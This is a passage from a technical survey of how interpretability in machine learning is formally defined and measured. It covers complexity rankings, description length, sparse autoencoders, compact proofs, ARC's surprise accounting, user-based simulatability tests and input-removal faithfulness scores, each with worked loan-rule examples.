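They also say that the definition of a step is a modelling choice. In the example, each step changes one weight. If a step could add an input and reset all the weights, a reader could start with the 0.42 model and go straight to the best formula, with no conflict between a good start and a good finish. "The price of interpretability", meaning the accuracy that a user gives up for a lower loss, therefore depends on the chosen kind of step, even when the data and the final model stay the same.

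### Answering questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, wanted to test the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They ranked each class of models by how hard it is, in the worst case, for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. All inputs and outputs are yes or no. The loan applicant who has a job, savings and a guarantor can illustrate the four questions:

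- Minimum change: can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? For this applicant one change is enough, the loss of the job.
- Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer of the input values fix the output whatever the other inputs are? Two values do, such as the job and the savings.
- Checking a sufficient reason: does a given set of values fix the output? The job alone does not.
- Counting completions: if only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With only the job known, three of the four ways do.

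The answers are obvious for three inputs, but the difficulty can grow very quickly as models get larger.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

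"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. Nobody knows a method that fast for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A computer can at least quickly check a proposed "yes" to an NP-complete problem or a proposed "no" to a coNP-complete one. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard. The #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are instead of whether one exists.

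Multilayer networks are never easier than the other two classes and are usually harder, which fits the common belief. But whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. The loan rule can be written as a linear model that gives 2 points for a job, 1 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves the loan at 3 points. Each input has its own importance, so a computer looking for the smallest sufficient reason can take the inputs in order of importance until the decision is fixed. In a tree, the importance of an input depends on the answers to the tree's other questions, so the computer may have to search through combinations of inputs.

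Counting is easier for trees. Every applicant ends up at exactly one endpoint of the tree, so a computer can count the combinations that reach each approving endpoint and add up the counts. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of points that reach a given total, and there is no known quick way to do this exactly when the weights are large and varied. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes manageable for linear models if the weights are small whole numbers or if an approximate answer will do, but neither change makes it manageable for networks.

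They also looked for a difference between shallow and deep networks. The categories in the table cannot show one, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer theory of difficulty, they proved that the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof depends on a standard but unproven assumption and on a limit on the number of digits in each weight. It also requires a gap this wide, so it does not settle whether the question is harder for 7 layers than for 6.

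Later papers extend the approach. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) adds questions about a model's overall logic to those about single decisions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) considers ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models. An ensemble can be hard to analyze even when each of its models is easy to read. Suppose an ensemble contains many small decision trees, each of which checks one condition on three inputs, and it approves an applicant only if every tree does. Finding out whether any applicant could be approved is then a standard NP-complete problem.

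*Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each input. Many people consider these models interpretable because they can plot each function on its own. With yes/no inputs, each function has only two values, so an additive model is equivalent to a linear model. Barceló and colleagues' result therefore implies that exact counting is hard for additive models too.

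These rankings measure time relative to the size of the model, which can make large models seem more interpretable than they are. For example, a rule might approve an application if the number of "yes" answers to 20 questions is even. A person can state this rule in one sentence and a small network can compute it, but a decision tree must check all 20 answers on every path, so it needs 1,048,576 endpoints. A computer can answer all but one of the four questions about this tree in polynomial time, but only because that time is measured against the tree's enormous size.

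The questions are also posed in terms of the model's own inputs. If the inputs are pixels, a minimum sufficient reason is a list of pixels, so whoever designed the input format has chosen the terms an explanation can use. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common opinion, and don't claim to have found the right definition. They acknowledge that the results depend on the questions they picked.

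### The length of a description

A more general approach measures the length of the explanation itself in bits, where one bit is enough to record one yes or no. The shortest explanation is useless if it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained, so the total has two parts:

*total cost = bits for the explanation + bits for what it leaves unexplained*

Suppose a bank's application form has 20 yes/no questions. A table of the bank's decision for every possible set of answers has 1,048,576 rows and takes one bit per row. If only the job, the savings and the guarantor matter, the description can be much shorter. There are 1,140 ways to choose three questions out of 20, so naming the right three takes log₂ 1,140 ≈ 10.2 bits. A table for the eight combinations of those three answers takes 8 more bits, for a total of about 18.

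Suppose the bank departs from the rule for ten particular sets of answers. Picking out ten rows from 1,048,576 takes about 178 bits, which brings the total to about 196. The exceptions make up about one row in 100,000 but nine-tenths of the description. A rule that also covered them would shorten the description if it added fewer than 178 bits. A manager who only wants to know roughly how the bank decides would probably leave the exceptions out, but an applicant who is one of them would care mostly about those.

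The 18 bits assume that both sides already have the numbered list of questions and know how to read the table. In a language with a single word for "has a job and either savings or a guarantor", the rule would be shorter still, but only for people who knew the word. The length of a program depends on its language in the same way. In APL, a language from the 1960s with its own symbols, the revenue calculation from the previous section is *+/P×Q*. This is very short, but anyone who does not know that *+/* means "add up the list" cannot understand it.

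Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, liken interpretability to description length, specifically Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Switching to another programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for huge amounts of data, but explanations for people are short, and the translator may be far longer than the explanation. Gambhir and colleagues also call interpretability user-defined and consider Newton's law of gravity equally interpretable whether its constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.0, although the first value takes more bits to specify.

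Experiments with people also suggest that compactness alone is not enough to make an algorithm predictable. Popowski (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked participants to predict what algorithms would do. Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithms were available (built on ideas that come readily to mind), compact, and aligned with how people apply those ideas, compared with 54% for the other algorithms. For most algorithms that failed at least one of the three conditions, participants did little better than the baseline.

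### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Description length has also given researchers a new way to judge sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations using a dictionary of features. Researchers usually train them to keep the number of active features low, on the assumption that sparse descriptions are easier to understand. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising the length of the description instead. They imagine sending a friend a short message for each piece of text, plus one copy of the dictionary for turning the messages back into activations. Each message has to identify the active features and give their values, which takes at most about

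*active features × (bits per value + log₂ of the dictionary size)*

One autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 65 active features per token (a word or part of a word) from a dictionary of 25,000. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its value, so each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time.

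Ayonrinde and colleagues give this last option a description length of 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, so they seem to have multiplied two terms that they should have added. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but its advantage over the sparsest option is much smaller than the published figures suggest. This autoencoder also loses some information, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, while the other two methods lose none.

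A sparser dictionary can have a longer description. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present half the time, independently of each other. A dictionary with one entry for each feature has one active entry on average and needs 2 bits. A dictionary with three entries, "A only", "B only" and "both", is sparser, with 0.75 active entries on average. But each entry is active a quarter of the time and takes about 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43. If A and B nearly always appeared together, adding an entry for "both" would shorten the description.

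Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest autoencoders learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that can appear in several digits. Strokes seem to be the most natural parts for a person to think about, though this is the team's own interpretation of the pictures, not a result from testing readers.

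They too found brevity insufficient, since a compressed computer file is short but nobody can read it. They also require that a person can understand each feature separately and add up the results, because there are far too many combinations of features to learn. This requirement is based on the limits of human memory rather than on description length.

Ayonrinde and colleagues count the dictionary as part of the full description, but their calculation for GPT-2 leaves it out. The friend needs only one copy, so its cost per token becomes negligible as the amount of text grows. But the dictionary has 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, about 19 million numbers in total. A person who wants to read the 1,405-bit messages has to learn what the entries mean, and that is most of the work. (A later section covers how well sparse autoencoders do on benchmarks.)

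### The length of a proof

A short explanation can be wrong. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by turning the explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should yield a short proof and a guaranteed accuracy close to the network's actual accuracy.

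They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The average accuracy was 99.92%. They studied one of the models and found that it gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They then confirmed by measurement that the others work the same way, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

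The simplest proof uses none of this and runs the network on each of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of what they had learned about the networks. Most of a proof's length records a calculation on the network's weights, so they estimated length by counting arithmetic operations. They also counted "unexplained dimensions", the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation were right.

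| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The cubic proof shows that if a network is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied ones. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof also groups the smaller numbers together and assumes the worst case for them. It is only about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

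In general, shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, so Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. They also found that some proofs of similar length, which approximate attention as depending only on the size of a number, gave better guarantees for networks where this approximation was more accurate. A proof can therefore test whether an explanation is faithful without relying on whether people find it convincing.

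The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always leaves out small details of the weights, which look like random noise. In practice the noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to allow for the worst way it could combine. When the team simplified each of four tables of weights separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. Larger networks have more places for errors to combine, so this could be a serious problem for applying the method to them.

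Proof length also differs from how much a person has to read to understand the network. "It looks for the largest number and copies it" is easy to understand and a complete explanation for most purposes. The sub-cubic proof takes two million operations because it covers the details that this sentence leaves out. Gross and colleagues chose how to divide the network into parts and which property to prove, and they say that the proofs did not lead them to qualitatively new insights.

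### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Its main reason, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, but this is a sensible guess as long as nobody has found a pattern in them. ARC would allow such guesses in explanations of networks, and revise them if someone points out a pattern. ARC used this approach to estimate the accuracy of the networks that find the largest number, and its estimate was much closer to the real accuracy than the figure the proofs could guarantee.

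Without a proof, there has to be another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's method, surprise accounting, uses a version of the two-part formula for description length:

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation*

The first term counts the coincidences noted in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences. ARC's example is a complicated circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs, whose output is TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

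| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the circuit ends with one removes much of the surprise. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and by itself saves only slightly more than that, but it is needed for the final step, which saves 84 bits. Bertsimas and colleagues' loss would penalise a path like this, where an important step brings almost no immediate improvement.

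If the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, both measured in bits, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this a full understanding. ARC hopes eventually to have computers search for explanations with low total surprise while a network is training. The adjustable parts of such an explanation might work somewhat like a sparse autoencoder, but ARC suggests this only as future work and has not demonstrated it.

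So far, researchers have fully understood only tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Some of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The version for lists of two has 10 weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC explained its accuracy with about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between pairs of numbers, and 22 for the fact that two other pairs are almost exactly equal. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. Researchers worked out what several parts of the larger network do, but they lack a way to combine these findings into a good estimate of its accuracy.

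ARC now mostly uses a different test, which is whether an estimate based on a network's structure can be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on ARC's research, the conjecture that this is always possible could lead to a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to pass this test for the network with 432 weights.

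Neither test involves a human reader. The 40-bit explanation starts by rescaling the network into a standard form and then works out which shapes its output can take. Neither step counts toward the 40 bits, because both would be the same whatever the weights were, but a reader who doesn't know the mathematics would probably find them the hardest part. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

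## Interpretability as a fit between a model and its user

ARC's 40-bit explanation may be clear to a mathematician but useless to a bank manager. Some researchers conclude that a model or explanation is interpretable only relative to a user, and they include the user in the definition. Their formulas measure how well a user performs a task, or predicts a model's output, using the model or an explanation of it.

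### Cutting the user's errors

Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, judge information by how far it reduces the user's errors. They call the user the target model, because it can be a machine as well as a person. A procedure that passes information to the target is δ-interpretable if

*error with the information ≤ δ × error without it*

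Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20% of cases without an explanation and 15% with one. The smallest δ that satisfies the formula is 15/20 = 0.75, so the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. A δ of 1 means the explanation made no difference, and a δ above 1 means it increased the errors.

The information only counts if the target can use it. In one of the paper's examples, the target is a linear model that predicts patients' medical costs from 32 broad groups of diagnoses. Information about how two diagnoses combine would be useless to it, because it can only add up separate inputs. But it can take extra inputs, and adding 19 categories from a more complex model cut its error from 103.64% of the average cost to 95.83%, a δ of about 0.925. The linear model was then slightly more accurate than the complex one, whose error was 96.52%.

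In another example the target was an engineer at a semiconductor factory. The researchers gave the engineer a list of at most four rules learned from production data. The engineer used the list to find a fault in the gas flows, and after the repair the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20% to 19%, so δ = 0.95. This figure depended on the engineer's skill as well as the rules, and a different engineer might have got nothing from the same list. The paper also reports a δ of 0.1 for a method that picks out the important words in book reviews. This lower δ doesn't make the method more interpretable than the rules, because the target, the task and the type of error were all different.

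The bigger problem is that δ measures the doctor's errors at the task, not the doctor's errors about the model. An adviser who always tells the doctor the right diagnosis gets a δ of 0, the best possible score, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the adviser reaches it. Dhurandhar and colleagues explicitly allow the information to come from an "oracle" of this kind. Conversely, a perfect explanation of a useless model has a δ of 1 if it leaves the doctor's diagnoses unchanged. For users who don't act on what they learn, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest measuring satisfaction, or confidence in the model, which would reward plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

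### Explanations that give away the answer

One improvement is to test simulatability by asking the user to predict the model's output instead of the right answer. But an explanation can leak the output too. "The bank approved the loan because the applicant qualifies" lets anyone predict the decision without knowing the bank's rule.

Rejecting every explanation that leaks the answer would mean rejecting some good ones. "A job and savings" is a good explanation of an approval, yet anyone who knows the rule can work out the decision from it without seeing the application. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time for a set of common-sense questions and about 97% for questions about how two sentences relate.

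They proposed a correction. An observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the output right from the explanation alone. The score is then

*gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone*

*leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)*

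Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations of loan decisions leak. The observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 100% on these, but falls from 60% to 50% on the other 20, whose explanations are confusing. The average gain across all 100 is 22 points, but the adjusted score is only (30 − 10)/2 = 10, because it weights the two groups equally.

The correction can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, the observer predicted one model's outputs 92.3% of the time when given its explanations, slightly more than the 90.1% for human explanations. But the model's adjusted score was −1.3, against 14.7 for the humans.

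The correction is only partial, because an explanation that just states the model's output still counts as a gain within the leaking group. Suppose a method states the output 99 times out of 100 and otherwise leaves the explanation blank. If the observer predicts the output correctly 70% of the time from the input alone, the gain is 30 points for the leaking explanations and 0 for the blank ones. The method scores 15, the average of the two, without giving any information about how the model works.

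If an explanation might give away the model's output, it is better to test observers on a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation and distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output being explained. Being told that a bank approved a loan doesn't help an observer predict what would happen if the applicant lost their job, but knowing the bank's rule for approving loans does.

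### Studying a rule and applying it

Researchers who build programs that learn logical rules have tested people's understanding on new cases, an idea they took from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who set out three criteria for machine learning in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as explicit rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches the rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has only studied the data.

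Muggleton and colleagues turned the last criterion into definitions in 2018. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, summarise them:

- Comprehensibility is the average accuracy with which people from a given population classify new cases after studying the program briefly, without looking at it again.
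- Inspection time is how long these people spend on average studying the program first.
- Textual complexity is the number of times that predicate symbols (names of properties or relations), function symbols and variables occur in the program.

Only textual complexity can be calculated without people. As a logic program, the loan rule has the two clauses "approve X if X has a job and X has savings" and "approve X if X has a job and X has a guarantor". They contain six predicate symbols and six occurrences of X, so the complexity is 12. A programmer could define "backup" to mean savings or a guarantor and write "approve X if X has a job and X has backup". Defining "backup" takes two more clauses, which brings the total to 14. Some readers might still find this version easier, which the count does not measure.

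A measure of comprehensibility also needs a baseline. The loan rule rejects five of the eight possible combinations of answers, so someone who rejects everybody is right 62.5% of the time if all eight are equally common. Michie's comparison with people who have studied only the data guards against mistaking such a score for understanding. The ban on looking at the program again is more questionable because it makes memory part of the test, so a long checklist would score badly even if anyone could follow it from a printed sheet.

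According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Muggleton and colleagues found that people who couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples could apply a machine-learned definition of it. Later results are less encouraging. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier study in which machine-learned explanations both helped and harmed people learning a game. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning (choosing which examples to ask about).

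### Two routes to one answer

A more abstract definition does without a teaching experiment. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same answer. On the first route, someone translates the model's input into the user's terms and the user predicts the result. On the second, the model runs and someone translates its output. In symbols,

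*user(translate(input)) = translate(model(input))*

They call this inference equivariance. Suppose the bank's computer receives the input (1, 0, 1), which translates to an applicant with a job, no savings and a guarantor. A loan officer who knows the rule predicts approval. The computer outputs 1, which translates to "approve", so the routes agree. If the officer has forgotten that guarantors count, the routes disagree for this applicant but agree for the other seven combinations.

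Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the rule is still partly interpretable to the forgetful officer. Pan and Zhang (2021) had already measured this degree in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, as the share of inputs for which the outputs of two systems, such as a model and a person, are close enough. Here the share is 7/8. They also use the letter δ, but for the largest difference between outputs that counts as a match, not for a reduction in errors.

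Checking every input is usually impossible. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Testing a sample is feasible, but it doesn't guarantee that the user and the model agree on the rest.

### The four symmetries

In the later paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that predicting a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not enough, because nobody can check all the outputs, the translation may be wrong, and a user who predicts correctly may still not understand the model's internal behaviour. They therefore add three conditions to inference equivariance and describe all four as symmetries, which in mathematics are transformations that preserve some structure.

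The first added condition, information invariance, makes checking easier by requiring a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything in the input that matters for the output. Only three of the 20 questions on the bank's form affect the decision, so a user can check 8 cases instead of 1,048,576. The 2025 paper includes a theorem that a full check can take fewer steps than going through every input only if a smaller set like this exists and the translation is sound.

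Concept-closure invariance concerns the translation. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that fit all the objects. A sound translation keeps the objects the same. For example, "black" can be translated into French as "noir", but not as "un" ("one"). Translation can also fail within one language. If the bank counts a pension as savings and an applicant doesn't, the applicant may memorize the rule and still predict the wrong decision.

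The last condition, structural invariance, is that the model has a form the user can reason with. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. A student who can reason only by adding up points cannot reproduce it. If either input alone earns enough points for a yes, and having neither does not, both together must also earn enough. A researcher who can also imagine a penalty that applies only when both inputs are yes can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

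This example shows why the user matters, but not that prediction falls short of understanding, since the student cannot predict the outputs either. A better example is a clerk who has memorised the bank's decision for each of the eight combinations. The clerk can predict every decision but may not know that savings and a guarantor are interchangeable. Pan and Zhang's stricter definition would rule out the clerk, because it requires the user's intermediate results to match the model's, and the clerk has none that corresponds to "savings or a guarantor".

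The added conditions also move some of the difficulty elsewhere. Suppose an image model first turns its 100 pixels into five yes/no concepts, such as "has a vertical line", and then uses only these to decide. A user can check the second step by going through 32 cases. But somebody still has to check that the first step recognises the concepts correctly, and that step has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. In an extreme case, a large network could do nearly all the computation in the first step and pass on a concept such as "creditworthy", which would leave the user almost nothing to check in the second step.

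Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that the four symmetries are sufficient. They answer the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user for a universal definition by pointing out that three of their conditions refer explicitly to the user. They would refine the symmetries or add another if researchers found a property that the current ones miss. This flexibility makes the framework more useful but the hypothesis harder to refute. They also conclude that several popular approaches do not qualify as interpretable, including decision trees that work on individual pixels and sparse autoencoders with an arbitrary network between concepts and output. They derive these conclusions from their definitions, not from tests with people, and they take as given which kinds of model a user can reason about.

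Pan and Zhang explain that they could not write down the human side of their definition because there may be infinitely many processes by which people recognise things, and people are unaware of some of them. For example, a person might recognise a handwritten 4 as a bent stroke crossed by a vertical one, as a stroke joined to a plus sign, or at a glance without noticing any parts. They settled for showing a person each feature of a network and asking whether it meant anything. This is practical, but a person can find a feature meaningful and still be wrong about what it does.

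### Language models as stand-in readers

Using a language model as the reader costs less than using a person, and researchers can test it thousands of times. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) used GPT-4 in three roles to calculate the LINT score. An explainer describes a program in everyday language, a verifier rejects descriptions that contain programming jargon, and a reconstructor writes a new program from the description alone. The LINT score is the similarity between the behaviour of the new program and that of the original, usually from 0 to 1, for the best of five reconstruction attempts.

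Ten ordinary programs, for jobs such as sorting a list, all scored 1. Versions that had won a contest for unreadable code all scored 0. The team also tested 20 programs for playing a strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that do nothing. The reconstructed programs chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time without the extra lines, 86.6% with some and 73.2% with more. A program picked at random from the same collection matched 73.3% of the time, so by this measure the explanations of the most cluttered programs didn't help to reconstruct them.

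These results are in the expected order, but no people took part, and the score compares only what the programs do. If the explanation is "it sorts the list", the reconstructor can score 1 with any sorting program, even if the original code was baffling. The loan rule and an eight-row table of the same decisions could both score 1. Bashir and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than the beginners meant to learn from the programs, and may know less about an unusual programming language than the intended readers. They call user studies the gold standard and advise against using LINT as a training target.

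### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Language models can also explain their own answers, and several recent papers measure whether these explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Observers saw a model's answer for one patient and predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in at most two respects, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The observers were five other language models. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

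*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, but one of their own tests suggests that most of it would come from any sensible explanation of the answer. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models, even though the substitute explanations came from models with no access to the original model's computation. The remaining difference was consistent across all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues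 take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

The average also hides some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

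People seem to gain less than these figures suggest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with language models and 28 volunteers. Explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study was small, so the exact gain is uncertain. But when the volunteers and a language model predicted answers to the same yes/no questions, they agreed only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

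A simulated observer may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, observers that saw no explanations or examples matched it more than 70% of the time. They must have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same cases were hard for both. Explanations added little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and another with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the observers' average score was 0.712 for both.

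Replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 0" makes the observer learn from the explanations, but Poché and colleagues showed that it also brings back leakage. The highest-scoring explanation revealed which profession each label stood for, but not how the classifier chose between them. They recommend including this kind of explanation in every such test as a check, using more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several language models as observers.

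A tool that reads a model's activations may not help an observer that already predicts the model well. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviour from ordinary use and tested which changes to the prompt altered it. For instance, one model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the team renamed two variables. An observer saw the conversation and a proposed change, and estimated whether the behaviour would change. Its estimates were no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone.

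The observer used the tools' output, which corrected some of its predictions and misled it on others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect. The observer had to guess the connection, and a different observer might guess better or worse.

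Whether a simulated user is good enough depends on who the real user is. If an AI company wants a language model to read explanations and flag misbehaviour, tests with that language model are tests with the real user. If the real users are people, the simulated user needs to be checked against them. Hase and colleagues also used a language model as their observer, and three of them did the same task themselves for 600 cases. In 159 of these, the explanation had helped the language model, but in 104 of the 159 it made no difference to the human, often because the human could already predict the output from the input alone.

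## Explanation quality as accuracy about the model

An explanation that helps one user may not help another, as the tests with simulated users showed. Many researchers prefer a standard that doesn't depend on the user, and judge an explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the model. They test faithfulness by changing the model's inputs, or the numbers inside it, and recording how the output changes.

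The loan rule is small enough to work out each of these measures by hand. The applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

### Removing parts of the input

If an explanation cites the inputs that mattered, the model should give the same output when it receives only those inputs, and a different output when it receives only the others. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that highlight words in a text, turned this idea into two scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reversed the sign of the sufficiency score so that higher is better for both:

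*sufficiency = output on the explanation alone − output on the full input*

*comprehensiveness = output on the full input − output with the explanation removed*

For a text classifier, the output is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. Adding the two formulas cancels the output on the full input, so the total cannot exceed 1.

The loan rule needs an answer to all three questions, so someone has to decide what to put in place of a removed answer. If the replacement is "no", the scores are:

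| Explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 0 | 1 |
| Job and guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Job | −1 | 1 |
| Savings | −1 | 0 |
| Job, savings and guarantor | 0 | 1 |

A job and savings are enough for approval, and a guarantor alone is not, so "job and savings" scores 0 and 1. These are the best possible scores, because the output on the full input is 1. "Job and guarantor" gets the same scores, so the test gives no reason to prefer one loan officer's explanation over the other's. The test does show that the job alone is not enough. But an explanation that cites all three answers also gets the best scores, although the applicant needed only two.

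Many methods rank the inputs instead of picking out a set. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes a version for rankings. It removes the top input, then the top two, and so on, and averages the drop in output over all the steps, including the one where nothing is removed. If the ranking is job, savings, guarantor, the drops are 0, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75. If the ranking is savings, job, guarantor, the drops are 0, 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.5.

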